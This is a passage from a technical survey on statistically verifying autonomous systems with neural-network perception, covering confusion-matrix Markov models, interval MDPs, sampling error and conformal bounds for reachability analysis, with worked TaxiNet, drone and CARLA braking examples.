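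When an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 pass the guard. On these, heading accuracy rises from 69.99% to 76% and distance accuracy from 62.39% to 65.78%. The network classified heading correctly on 42% of the 1,983 rejected images, so the guard finds images the network gets wrong but also rejects many it gets right.

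To model the guarded system, the engineers build new confusion matrices from the images that pass the guard. The charts show lower error probabilities for both requirements. Calculated by hand, the chance of exceeding the heading limit within two moves falls from 0.98% to 0.43%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway on the third move falls from 0.91% to 0.39%. Heading accuracy rose by only six percentage points, but both chances more than halve because the guard reduces the probability of the most dangerous mistake, estimating a right heading as left, from 0.107 to 0.048.

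The model uses a single pass rate of 82.1% for all states. In the published counts, the rate varies from 79% for images with a straight heading to 95% for images with a left heading. A separate rate for each state would be easy to add, and Păsăreanu and colleagues mention this option.

### Designing the controller around the errors

The TaxiNet study took the controller as given. DeepDECS, an earlier method that several of the same researchers helped to develop, uses the confusion matrices to design the controller. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) is the published version.

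In their main example, a mobile robot travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The robot must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and the designers also want the journey to be short. The method has three stages:

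1. Apply one or more checks to each test image or other input, and build a separate confusion matrix for every combination of results. Two checks give four matrices.
2. Take a Markov chain that describes the robot with perfect perception, and add the errors from these matrices to it.
3. Search for controllers that meet the requirements and offer the best trade-offs between safety and speed. A controller can respond differently to the same prediction depending on which checks the input passed.

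The two checks are whether the network's calibrated score is at least 0.8 and whether the prediction stays the same under small changes to the input. The score only sorts the inputs into groups, and the probabilities come from counting correct predictions in each group. If predictions that pass both checks are right much more often than the rest, the controller can go ahead on those and wait otherwise.

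Calinescu and colleagues also applied the method to a car that has to keep its driver attentive. The University of York's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes a network that predicts how quickly the driver would respond to a request to take over, and a controller that issues visual, acoustic or haptic alerts when the driver seems too distracted. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the approach to systems that update both the network and the controller's parameters during operation.

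The guarantees for these controllers hold for the Markov model with the measured error rates. DeepDECS doesn't calculate confidence intervals for those rates. This matters more when searching for a controller than when analysing a fixed one, because the search tends to favour controllers that benefit from chance errors in the matrices. The best of many simulated policies tends to look better than it is for the same reason.

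### Separate tables for bright and dark

A single confusion matrix averages over all the conditions in the dataset. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. They therefore built a confusion matrix for each condition and divided each run into 20-step stretches of constant lighting.

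For each kind of stretch, they raise the matrix of one-step transition probabilities to the 20th power. From the result they read off a vector $b$, which holds the probability of failing during the stretch from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, which holds the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. Two stretches in a row then fail with probabilities

$$b_1 + A_1 b_2,$$

since the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. Computing $A$ and $b$ for both conditions took about 80 seconds, and combining them into longer sequences takes almost no extra time.

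Watson and colleagues assumed that the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9 and otherwise in the worst possible state. The probabilities of failure over two stretches, 40 steps in all, were:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled: drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

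The pooled row corresponds to the earlier method, which uses a single table. The pooled figure is about ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and only a little over half the correct figure for one that taxis only in the dark. An airline could use the separate figures to restrict the system to daylight, but would have no reason to if it had only the pooled figure.

Often nobody knows in advance which conditions will come up, or in what order. Watson and colleagues have a rule for this case. Suppose we can find a set of starting distributions from which every kind of stretch fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ and leaves the surviving aircraft with a distribution in the same set. Then any sequence of $k$ stretches fails with probability at most

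$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet in bright light only, the rule works with $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the probability of at least one failure in ten stretches is at most 0.096. When bright and dark stretches can occur in any order, the analysis uses $\epsilon = 0.306$, and the bound is already 0.84 after five stretches. The second bound is valid but mostly confirms that the system should not operate in the dark.

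The rule was more useful in a simulation of a small racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. Watson and colleagues treated left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. On straights, the failure probability was zero for any number of segments, given a suitable start. From a good start, the failure probability was 0.338 for four left turns in a row and 0.069 for four right turns. The car might therefore be acceptable only on a clockwise circuit. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because their models are very coarse.

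Having a separate table of error rates for each condition requires a dataset for each one, and someone has to think of the conditions first. The tables also treat each condition as either present or absent, even though light fades gradually.

### Deliberately pessimistic error rates

Another weakness of a table with a few rows is that the network's error rate can change within the range of positions each row covers. An obstacle detector, for example, usually works better the closer it gets to the obstacle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle.

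The first test used a formula in place of the detector, so the true probabilities were known. The chance of detecting the obstacle in one frame was 0.38 at 40 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.62 at 30 metres. If the model treats everything between 30 and 40 metres as one state, 10,000 frames spread evenly over that range give a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.51 for the chance of detection. This interval is good for the average over the ten metres but wrong for a car at 40 metres.

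Their method constructs an interval MDP in three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability, with $\delta$ divided by the number of bins.
3. Fit a smooth logistic curve to all the data, measure how much it rises or falls across each bin, and extend the interval by that amount at both ends.

In the example, the curve changes by about 0.245 between 30 and 40 metres, so the interval becomes roughly 0.245 to 0.755. Narrower bins need less extension, but each contains fewer frames, which makes the interval from step 2 wider. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of avoiding a crash lies in the range the model checker computes. The proof requires that the extension is at least as large as the real change within each bin, and that the rest of the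 model includes everything the car can do. The method doesn't verify the first requirement, which is an assumption about the fitted curve.

The second test used a real detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 frames from 500 drives towards a parked car at 6 metres per second and built their models from those frames. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres from the parked car at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the probability of a crash.

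The ranges from the full method were consistent with this result for every bin width. A model that used the measured rates without intervals was wrong for every bin width. Intervals without the extension worked only for narrow bins, and intervals taken from the logistic curve alone failed for narrow bins. This is good evidence that plain error rates can mislead. It is weaker evidence for the full method, because its ranges become very wide with large bins and so are more likely to contain the right answer. All the runs also used the same kind of obstacle, a red Toyota Prius.

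### Errors that come in runs

All of these models draw a new estimate at every step from the row for the current state, regardless of whether the last estimate was wrong, so they assume that errors in successive frames are independent given the state. This is doubtful for a camera, because two frames taken a moment apart share the same sunlight, wet concrete and dirt on the lens.

Suppose each frame has an error probability of 0.01, and an accident requires errors in five frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of five in a row is $0.01^5$, or 1 in 10 billion. If one patch of glare causes all five, it is 1 in 100. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell which figure is right by collecting more separate images. Now suppose glare affects one run in fifty, and the network errs independently with probability 0.5 on each frame in glare and never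 on other frames. The error rate per frame is again 0.01, but five errors in a row have probability 1 in 1,600, which is still far higher than if all errors were independent.

Putting an interval around the error rate does not solve this problem. With a range of 0.005 to 0.02, the highest probability an interval MDP can find is $0.02^5$, about 1 in 300 million. But during glare, the error rate is 0.5 or higher, far outside that range.

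Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. Badithela and colleagues analyse a case in which a fast car has to slow down at nine successive steps and then stop for a pedestrian. With their illustrative error rates, the car slows down with probability 12/15 at each step and recognises the pedestrian at the last step with probability 10/15. Under independence, it stops with probability $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, which is about 0.09 (the paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point). But if the network gave the same answer for the same pedestrian every time, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67. Correlation raises the probability of success when success requires many correct answers in a row, and of failure when failure requires many errors in a row.

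The size of the effect has to be calculated for each system. The accuracy figures for TaxiNet imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average probability of failure would be at most about 0.33, compared with the pooled figure of 0.307. Keeping the light constant during a run therefore changes TaxiNet's average very little, probably because two or three bad estimates are enough to cause a failure.

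The run-time guard is much more sensitive to the assumption that images are independent. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 1 in 30 million, so the guarded aircraft almost never aborts. But the ten images are taken in quick succession and show the same stretch of taxiway. If whatever spoiled one image also spoiled the next nine, the aircraft would abort at 18% of its steps.

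Correlation also affects the data used to build the tables. The 181,000 frames in the CARLA study came from 500 drives, with roughly nine frames per drive in each five-metre bin. The Clopper-Pearson formula treats all the frames as independent. If the nine frames from each drive always agreed, each bin would contain only 500 independent observations, and its interval should be about three times as wide.

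One remedy is to add the common cause to the state. Watson and colleagues do this for lighting, although errors within a dark stretch remain independent in their model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) represents the cause as a hidden environment with its own probability distribution. A later section discusses what happens when that environment changes. If nobody knows the cause, engineers can count how often one error follows another in recorded sequences, and add to the state whether the last estimate was wrong. They can also compare the model's prediction with complete runs, in which the errors have whatever correlation the camera and network produce. The 500 braking runs in CARLA provided such a comparison, but for only one starting distance and speed.

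## Carrying sampling error through the model checker

TaxiNet estimated a right heading as left in 211 of 1,972 images, so the model checker used 0.107 as the probability of that error. Another 1,972 images would have given a slightly different estimate. The usual way to account for this sampling error is an interval MDP, like the one Cleaveland and colleagues built for a braking car. The same method works for any Markov chain or MDP whose transition probabilities can be estimated from counts.

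### An interval for every transition

1. For each state and action, count how often each successor followed.
2. Turn each count into a confidence interval for the transition probability, for example with the Clopper-Pearson formula. If the model has $m$ unknown probabilities, give each interval an error allowance of $\delta/m$.
3. Put the intervals into the model in place of the single numbers. The result is an interval MDP.
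4. Compute the highest and lowest probability of failure over all the models that the intervals allow.

The division by $m$ comes from the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most $\delta/m$, the chance that any of them misses is at most $\delta$. The intervals need not be independent, which matters because those in one row all come from the same observations. When every interval contains its true value, the true model is among those the checker covers, so the true probability of failure lies in the computed range. This gives a nested guarantee with confidence level $1-\delta$.

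Dividing $\delta$ among $m$ probabilities widens each interval only modestly. A Hoeffding interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2m/\delta)/(2n)}$ to either side of the estimate, so $m$ appears only inside the logarithm. For $\delta = 0.05$, the 34 entries of the TaxiNet tables make each interval 1.4 times as wide as it would be for a single probability, and a million entries would make it 2.2 times as wide.

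Researchers differ on what to count in $m$. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) divides $\delta$ among all combinations of state, action and successor, while *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) leaves out transitions that are certain to happen. In a model with 100 states, four actions and three possible successors for each action, there are 40,000 combinations but only 1,200 possible transitions. Using the larger number widens a Hoeffding interval by about 15%.

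*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares intervals of this kind with point estimates and with intervals that start from a prior guess and change as data arrive. All three approach the true probabilities as the data grow, but only the first has a guarantee for a finite dataset.

### Finding the worst case

Suppose that a vehicle's next step has three possible outcomes, and that we already know the probability of a later failure from each:

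| Successor | Interval for its probability | Failure probability from there |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.001 |
| Near miss | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Crash | 0 to 0.01 | 1 |

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all take their upper values, which add up to 1.06. To find the worst case, start with the lower values, which add up to 0.92, and hand out the remaining 0.08 to the most dangerous successors first. The crash gets 0.01 and reaches its limit. The near miss gets 0.06 and reaches its limit of 0.08. The last 0.01 goes to the safe successor, which ends up with 0.91. The worst case is

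$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0.05 + 0.91 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0149.$$

Assigning the 0.08 in the opposite order gives the best case, about 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the crash. If more data lowered the crash's upper limit from 0.01 to 0.001, the worst case would fall to 0.0059.

Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every state. Write $V_k(s)$ for the worst-case probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$. It starts at 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, and for the others each round computes

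$$V_k(s) = \max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $P$ ranges over the distributions that the intervals for $s$ allow. If a controller can choose among actions, the algorithm computes this maximum for each action and takes the smallest. Sorting the successors is the only extra work compared with an ordinary MDP, so the method copes with large models. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) traces interval MDPs to work by Givan and colleagues in 2000, and dynamic programming with uncertain probabilities to Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005.

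### Why the range widens over long runs

In the three-state model of the taxiing aircraft, a centred aircraft begins to drift with probability 0.1 and a drifting one leaves the taxiway with probability 0.1. Suppose engineers know only that each figure lies between 0.08 and 0.12, roughly what 1,000 observations of each state would tell them. The probability of leaving the taxiway is then:

| Steps | Lowest | With both at 0.1 | Highest |
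|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.447 | 0.598 | 0.727 |

The range widens because the same error can have an effect at every step. In general, if the distribution for each step can be wrong by $\eta$, the probability of failing within $k$ steps can be wrong by up to $k\eta$. (The range narrows again only on runs so long that failure is almost certain.) To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over ten steps by this rule, engineers need to estimate each transition probability to within 0.001. With Hoeffding's formula and $\delta = 0.05$, that takes about 2.2 million observations of each of the two states. Simulating whole runs gives the same guarantee after 18,445 runs.

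The rule is pessimistic, but simulation also gives a narrower interval in practice. If 80 of 1,000 simulated ten-step runs leave the taxiway, the 95% interval is 0.064 to 0.099, compared with 0.053 to 0.112 in the table. Part of the difference arises because the simulated runs contain nearly five times as many steps. The rest arises because the worst case assumes that both estimates are wrong in the harmful direction at once, though errors in separate estimates often cancel.

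An interval MDP also becomes too pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps, and the wind blows from the west with an unknown probability $w$ and otherwise from the east. West wind endangers the drone at the first gap and east wind at the second, so it crashes with probability $0.1w$ at the first and $0.1(1-w)$ at the second. The total probability of a crash is between 0.0975 and 0.1 for any $w$. An interval MDP represents each gap's crash probability only as an interval from 0 to 0.1. It therefore allows both to be 0.1, which no value of $w$ permits, and gives a range of 0 to 0.19 for the total.

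Treating the uncertainty in each state as independent is called rectangularity. It makes robust value iteration fast, because the algorithm can solve each state separately. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, object that the assumption is unrealistic for weather and for network protocols, where the rate of lost messages does not depend on what the protocol is doing.

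### Formulas instead of intervals

One alternative is to keep each unknown probability as a symbol. FACT, a model checker that Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson published in 2016, does this for Markov chains. It calculates a confidence interval for each unknown probability, derives a formula for the requirement in terms of these unknowns, and then searches for the formula's highest and lowest values inside the intervals (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021, *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*). For the drone, the formula would contain $w$ in both places, so the two crash probabilities could not both be 0.1.

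However, the formulas grow quickly. Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to compute intervals for TaxiNet at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, but within a two-hour limit they could not go beyond a horizon of 4. This horizon allows three moves, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway, so the published intervals cover only the shortest possible accident. With exact probabilities instead of intervals, PRISM easily handled a horizon of 30.

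FACT also had trouble with the probability that the run-time guard aborts, which is around one in a million. The intervals should have widened steadily as the confidence level rose, but they did not. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software handled such small probabilities poorly.

### Transitions that nobody has observed

To reach a horizon of 4, Păsăreanu and colleagues also left out every transition that never occurred in their data, though they acknowledge that each should have its own interval. When they included these transitions, the easiest analysis at a horizon of 3 took 141 seconds instead of 6, and no analysis at a longer horizon finished. The two versions produced almost the same intervals.

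Zero observations do not show that a probability is zero. Of the 2,101 images with a left heading, TaxiNet estimated none as right. The one-sided 95% upper bound for this mistake is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/2101} \approx 0.0014,$$

and it rises to 0.0031 if $\delta$ is shared among all 34 entries. The mistake would be dangerous. An aircraft that is already pointing left would appear to point right, and unless the network also placed it left of the centreline, the controller would turn it further left. In the model, that turn immediately breaks the limit on heading.

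From a position left of the line with a left heading, the observed error rates give about 6 chances in 100,000 of breaking the heading limit on the next move. Adding the unobserved mistake at its upper bound of 0.0014 raises this to about 96 in 100,000. The overall result hardly changes, because nearly all the failures in the model happen on the right, where the network is much worse. This explains why the two sets of intervals were so close. If Boeing retrained the network until it recognised right headings as accurately as left ones, the unobserved mistakes would account for most of the worst-case risk, so leaving them out is least safe for the best networks.

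Păsăreanu and colleagues mention another option, which is to prove by analysing the network that a particular mistake cannot happen. The transition for that mistake can then be safely left out.

For requirements without a time limit, the result can depend on whether a transition is possible at all. Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of model. In a white-box model, the probabilities are known. In a grey-box model, engineers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. In a black-box model, they don't know even that, so they need another assumption, such as a minimum value for every nonzero probability. If that minimum is 0.001, then 2,995 observations without a particular transition rule it out with 95% confidence.

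An interval that starts at zero causes a further difficulty, because the worst-case environment may then delete the transition. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* explains that robust value iteration can handle this when computing the probability of reaching a state, but the possible deletion complicates the analysis for some other requirements. If engineers know the transition is possible, they can replace the zero with a very small positive number.

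### Collecting more data where it matters

If the computed range is too wide to settle the question, the engineers need more data. Most algorithms for learning an MDP with a PAC guarantee repeatedly sample transitions, build an interval MDP, and solve it for an upper and a lower bound, until the bounds are within $\epsilon$ of each other. The algorithm examines the data in every round, so $\delta$ has to cover all the rounds. Kueffner and colleagues divide $\delta$ once, among the state-action pairs, and give each pair its own confidence sequence. Their tool can then update the bounds after every sample and direct the next runs towards states where the bounds are still far apart. It can also test the whole distribution over successors at once, which avoids dividing $\delta$ again among the individual successors.

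Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, obtain such a guarantee from very little information. Their algorithm can only choose actions and observe the next state, and it stores a fixed number of values for each state-action pair instead of a table of transitions. It still gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability of ever reaching a target. They mainly aimed to prove that this is possible. According to Kueffner and colleagues, algorithms of this type need astronomical numbers of samples even for toy examples.

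When engineers can test a system's components separately, they also have to decide how to divide the testing among them. VERACITY, the tool that Alasmari and colleagues built on top of FACT, does this in rounds. It first looks for a requirement that seems close to being refuted, because one violation is enough to show that the system doesn't meet its requirements. Otherwise it considers all the undecided requirements and gives more weight to those whose limit lies near the middle of a wide interval. It then uses the formulas from FACT to work out how strongly each component affects the result. If the failure probability is $p_1 + 0.01\,p_2$, for example, the component behind $p_1$ has a hundred times the effect of the one behind $p_2$. Finally, it divides each component's weighted effect by the cost of testing that component once.

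The main example is a service that monitors chronically ill patients at home. It relies on three outside services, for medical analysis, pharmacy deliveries and alarms. Each test of the alarm service costs twice as much as a test of either of the others. VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at a testing cost of 55,000, compared with 125,000 when each service got an equal share. At the 95% confidence level, VERACITY was cheaper in about 79% of 33 random variations of the example. For an online shop, it was cheaper in about 73% of 30 cases.

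The savings are convincing, but the stated confidence is less so. VERACITY calculates each round's intervals at the full confidence level and stops once they settle the question, which is the same mistake of checking repeatedly without correcting for it. At 5,000 per round, the patient-monitoring example took 11 rounds. FACT's intervals are conservative, which may offset some of the error, but the procedure does not guarantee 95% confidence in the final verdict. Dividing $\delta$ among the rounds would fix this but reduce the savings.

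### Testing components instead of whole runs

Simulating whole runs was more efficient than estimating transitions in the taxiing example, where failures were common. For rare failures, the comparison can go the other way. Suppose an accident happens only if three independent components all fail in the same run, and the requirement is that this happens at most once in a million runs. Testing whole runs without using this structure takes

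$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{10^{-6}} \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

runs without an accident, for 95% confidence. But because $0.01^3$ is one in a million, it is also enough to show that each component fails at most once in a hundred trials. The union bound gives each component an error allowance of 0.05/3, and the number of failure-free trials for each is

$$\frac{\ln(60)}{-\ln(0.99)} \approx 407.4,$$

which rounds up to 408. The total is 1,224 trials instead of 3 million. A shared cause, such as a power cut that disables all three components, removes this gain.

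A test that allows no failures is also likely to reject good components. If each of the three has a true failure rate of one in a thousand, the chance that they all complete 408 trials without a failure is only about 29%. Allowing each component up to three failures in 1,000 trials gives the same statistical guarantee and raises the chance that all three pass to about 94%. This takes 3,000 trials in total, still only a thousandth of the three million runs.

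The same idea applies to larger models. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes the state by several variables and learns a separate distribution for each, given only the variables that influence it. For example, three components with ten states each have 1,000 joint states and a million possible transitions. If each component's next state depends only on its own present state, only 300 probabilities need to be estimated. The method gives a bound on the worst-case performance that holds after any number of observations. It too requires the variables to change independently of one another, given the present state.

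### Conditions that vary from day to day

An interval describes weather poorly, because a worst-case analysis that includes a rare storm will reject a drone that can fly on most days but not in that storm. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty for which we know only the possible values from uncertainty that has a probability distribution. If there are good records, weather is the second kind, and we can ask on what share of days the drone meets its requirement.

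Badings and colleagues answer this with the scenario approach, which derives guarantees from a finite sample of situations. For a drone that carries a load through a valley, an analyst draws a day's weather at random from the records, sets all the weather-dependent transition probabilities to that day's values, and uses an ordinary model checker to find out whether some strategy meets the requirement. The analyst repeats this for many days and counts the successes. If the drone can meet the requirement on 950 of 1,000 sampled days, for example, a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound gives 95% confidence that it can do so on at least 93.7% of all days.

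Each sampled day sets all the probabilities together, so the drone never faces an impossible combination of winds. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many states or uncertain parameters the model has. In the experiments, a few thousand samples gave tight bounds, including for a drone model with 900 random parameters.

The result contains three probabilities: the required probability of success on a given day, the share of days on which the drone meets it, and the confidence level of the statistical procedure. The analysis assumes that the operators know the weather before take-off and can choose a strategy to suit it. If the drone has to use the same strategy every day, the share of days that meet the requirement may be much lower.

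### Probabilities that come from a trained model

In some Markov models, a trained model supplies the transition probabilities. For example, a hospital might use a trained model to predict a patient's chance of recovery based on age, sex and treatment, and then use a Markov chain to estimate costs over the following years. In *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*, Maaz and Chan (2025) compute the exact best and worst results across a group of patients, such as everyone over 65. Their method also avoids impossible combinations of probabilities, because all the probabilities come from the same patient's data.

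The difficulty is that the expected total $v$ depends on itself. With transition matrix $P$, rewards $r$ and discount factor $\lambda$,

$$v = \lambda P v + r.$$

For a single patient, $P$ is fixed, and this is a simple system of linear equations. For a group of patients, both $P$ and $v$ can vary, and their product makes the problem bilinear, which is much harder to solve. Maaz and Chan first calculate limits for each output of the trained model, then for the transition probabilities and rewards, and then for $v$. They pass all of these limits to a standard solver, which then has much less to search.

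For decision trees of depth 6, this reduced the average time from 82.1 seconds to 0.7, a factor of 117. For depth 8, the time fell from 665.3 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 391. Most of the gain came from the simple limit that no total can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\lambda)$ if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$. Neural networks were harder. Without the added limits, the solver ran out of time on every network, even one with a single hidden layer of five neurons. With them, it solved every case with one hidden layer but often ran out of time with two layers of 20 neurons. The method is far from handling a network that processes camera images.

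Maaz and Chan applied the method to a 20-state model of patients after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, with a decision tree trained on data from 22,017 cases in Canada. They found that the maximum net monetary benefit, a measure that weighs health gains against costs, was about 50% higher for men than for women.

These results are exact for the decision tree, but the tree may be wrong about patients. If it predicts a 2% chance of death for a group in which 4% die, the solver will compute an exact optimum from the wrong probability. The method has no $\delta$, because it does not account for the number of cases behind each prediction. One way to include sampling error would be to use held-out data to count the outcomes in each leaf of the tree, and replace the leaf's prediction with an interval. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves, so the union bound would widen Hoeffding intervals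 by a factor of only about 1.6, but the intervals for leaves with few patients would still be very wide.

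## Bounding the network's error and verifying every case inside the bound

Engineers can model a taxiing aircraft using its exact position and equations of motion, instead of the discrete states and per-state error rates that an interval MDP needs. They then use data only to bound how far the network's estimate can be from the truth. A separate calculation covers every sequence of errors within that bound, so it doesn't need the confusion-matrix models' assumption that errors are independent.

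### From calibration errors to a bound

Conformal prediction is a way of getting such a limit from a sample of errors:

1. Set aside $n$ cases, such as images, that played no part in training and whose true answers are known.
2. Compute a score for each case, for example the distance in metres between the estimated and the true position.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the bound.

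With 99 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the rank is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 2 metres, the error on a new image is at most 2 metres with probability at least 95%. This holds if the new image is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orders of the 100 images are equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and it exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest.

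The argument holds for any network and any error distribution as long as the cases are exchangeable, which independent samples from one distribution always are. If the rank exceeds $n$, there is no finite bound, so the method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ cases, or 19 for $\delta = 0.05$.

### Computing every state the errors allow

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. Suppose that an aircraft is $x_k$ metres from the centreline at step $k$, the network estimates this distance with an error of $v_k$, and the controller steers to halve the estimated distance. Then

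$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_k + v_k) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_k - v_k).$$

If the aircraft starts within 1 metre of the line and no error exceeds 2 metres, it is within 1.5 metres of the line after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, and never more than 2 metres from it. Boeing's limit for TaxiNet was 8 metres, so this aircraft would be safe.

The aircraft can leave the computed set only if some error in the run exceeds the bound. If all the errors stay within the bound with probability at least $1-\delta$, the aircraft stays in the set with at least that probability. The true probability of an accident may be far below $\delta$, because many errors above the bound do no harm.

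Real dynamics are rarely this simple. For nonlinear systems, tools enclose the reachable states in shapes that are easier to compute with, such as Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error. Each enclosure includes some states that the system cannot reach, and the excess tends to grow with each step. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) describes these tools as still limited when applied to neural controllers for systems with many dimensions or over long time horizons.

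### The cost of a long run

All 50 errors in a 50-step run have to stay within their bounds, so a bound that holds for 95% of images is not enough. One solution is to compute a separate bound for each step and divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among them. If $\delta = 0.05$ is divided equally, each step gets 0.001, and a finite bound at that level needs at least 999 calibration runs. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error that occurred at that step, so a single unusual image can determine it.

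It is usually better to score each run by its largest error. Each run then counts as one case, so $\delta$ does not have to be divided. Nineteen runs are enough for a finite bound, and with 999 runs the rank is 950, which leaves the 49 worst runs above the bound. The errors within a run can be correlated in any way, since only the runs have to be exchangeable. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point for a controller that estimates its state from sensors. It also notes that engineers need to know the true state throughout every calibration run to compute the errors.

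The drawback is that one difficult moment sets the bound for the whole run. If a network is usually accurate to 0.2 metres but errs by 2 metres in one bend, the reachability analysis has to allow for errors of 2 metres everywhere.

### A different bound for each region

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a preliminary study from February 2025, proposed making the bound depend on the system's state. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They divide the state space into $M$ box-shaped regions and give each region its own share of $\delta$. A run's score for a region is the largest error while the run is in that region. With equal shares, seven regions need at least 139 calibration runs through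 each region, whereas separate bounds for 90 time steps would need 1,799 runs.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates, chooses the boundaries between regions. It prioritizes tight bounds in regions that the system visits often or early, because early errors have longer to grow. The algorithm doesn't use the calibration runs that determine the bounds, but a separate set. Otherwise it could pick regions where the errors happened to be small in the calibration runs.

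The first benchmark was Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image. Geng and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the bounds, with $\delta = 0.05$, and added up the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps. They compared their results with a method that Matthew Cleaveland and others had published in 2024, which varies the bound over time instead. The table gives the results for equal shares of $\delta$ and the smallest result for the time-based method:

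| Bounds | Total width | Computing time (hours) | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 116.4 | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 107.3 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.508 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

Using seven regions gave a total about 21% smaller than the time-based method's, but took five times as long. Using two regions did much worse than the time-based method. No experiment used one bound for the whole state space, which would presumably do even worse. Dividing $\delta$ unequally among the regions changed the total by less than 4%.

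State-dependent bounds helped a lot on the first benchmark but very little on the second, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The best total area was 2.456 square metres, about half a percent less than the 2.469 of the time-based method. The analysis also proved a slightly larger distance from the walls, 20.95 centimetres compared with 19.99 at best.

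Most of the computing time for the racing car came from its controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. When the possible estimates include both positive and negative values, the analysis has to follow both actions, so the number of branches can double at each step. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches into one larger set. With a limit of 25 branches, analysing five seconds of driving took 49 hours and proved only that the car stays at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With a limit of 300, it took 212 hours and proved the 20.95 centimetres.

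The Mountain Car experiment with blurred images shows that the method can handle images unlike those the network was trained on. The calibration and test runs had the same blur, so the experiment did not test whether the bounds would still hold if conditions changed after calibration.

### Average coverage and the calibration set actually drawn

In conformal prediction, the usual 95% is an average over both the engineers' random draw of calibration cases and the draw of the new case. It is therefore not a nested guarantee, which treats the two separately, with $\delta$ for the data and $\epsilon$ for the new case.

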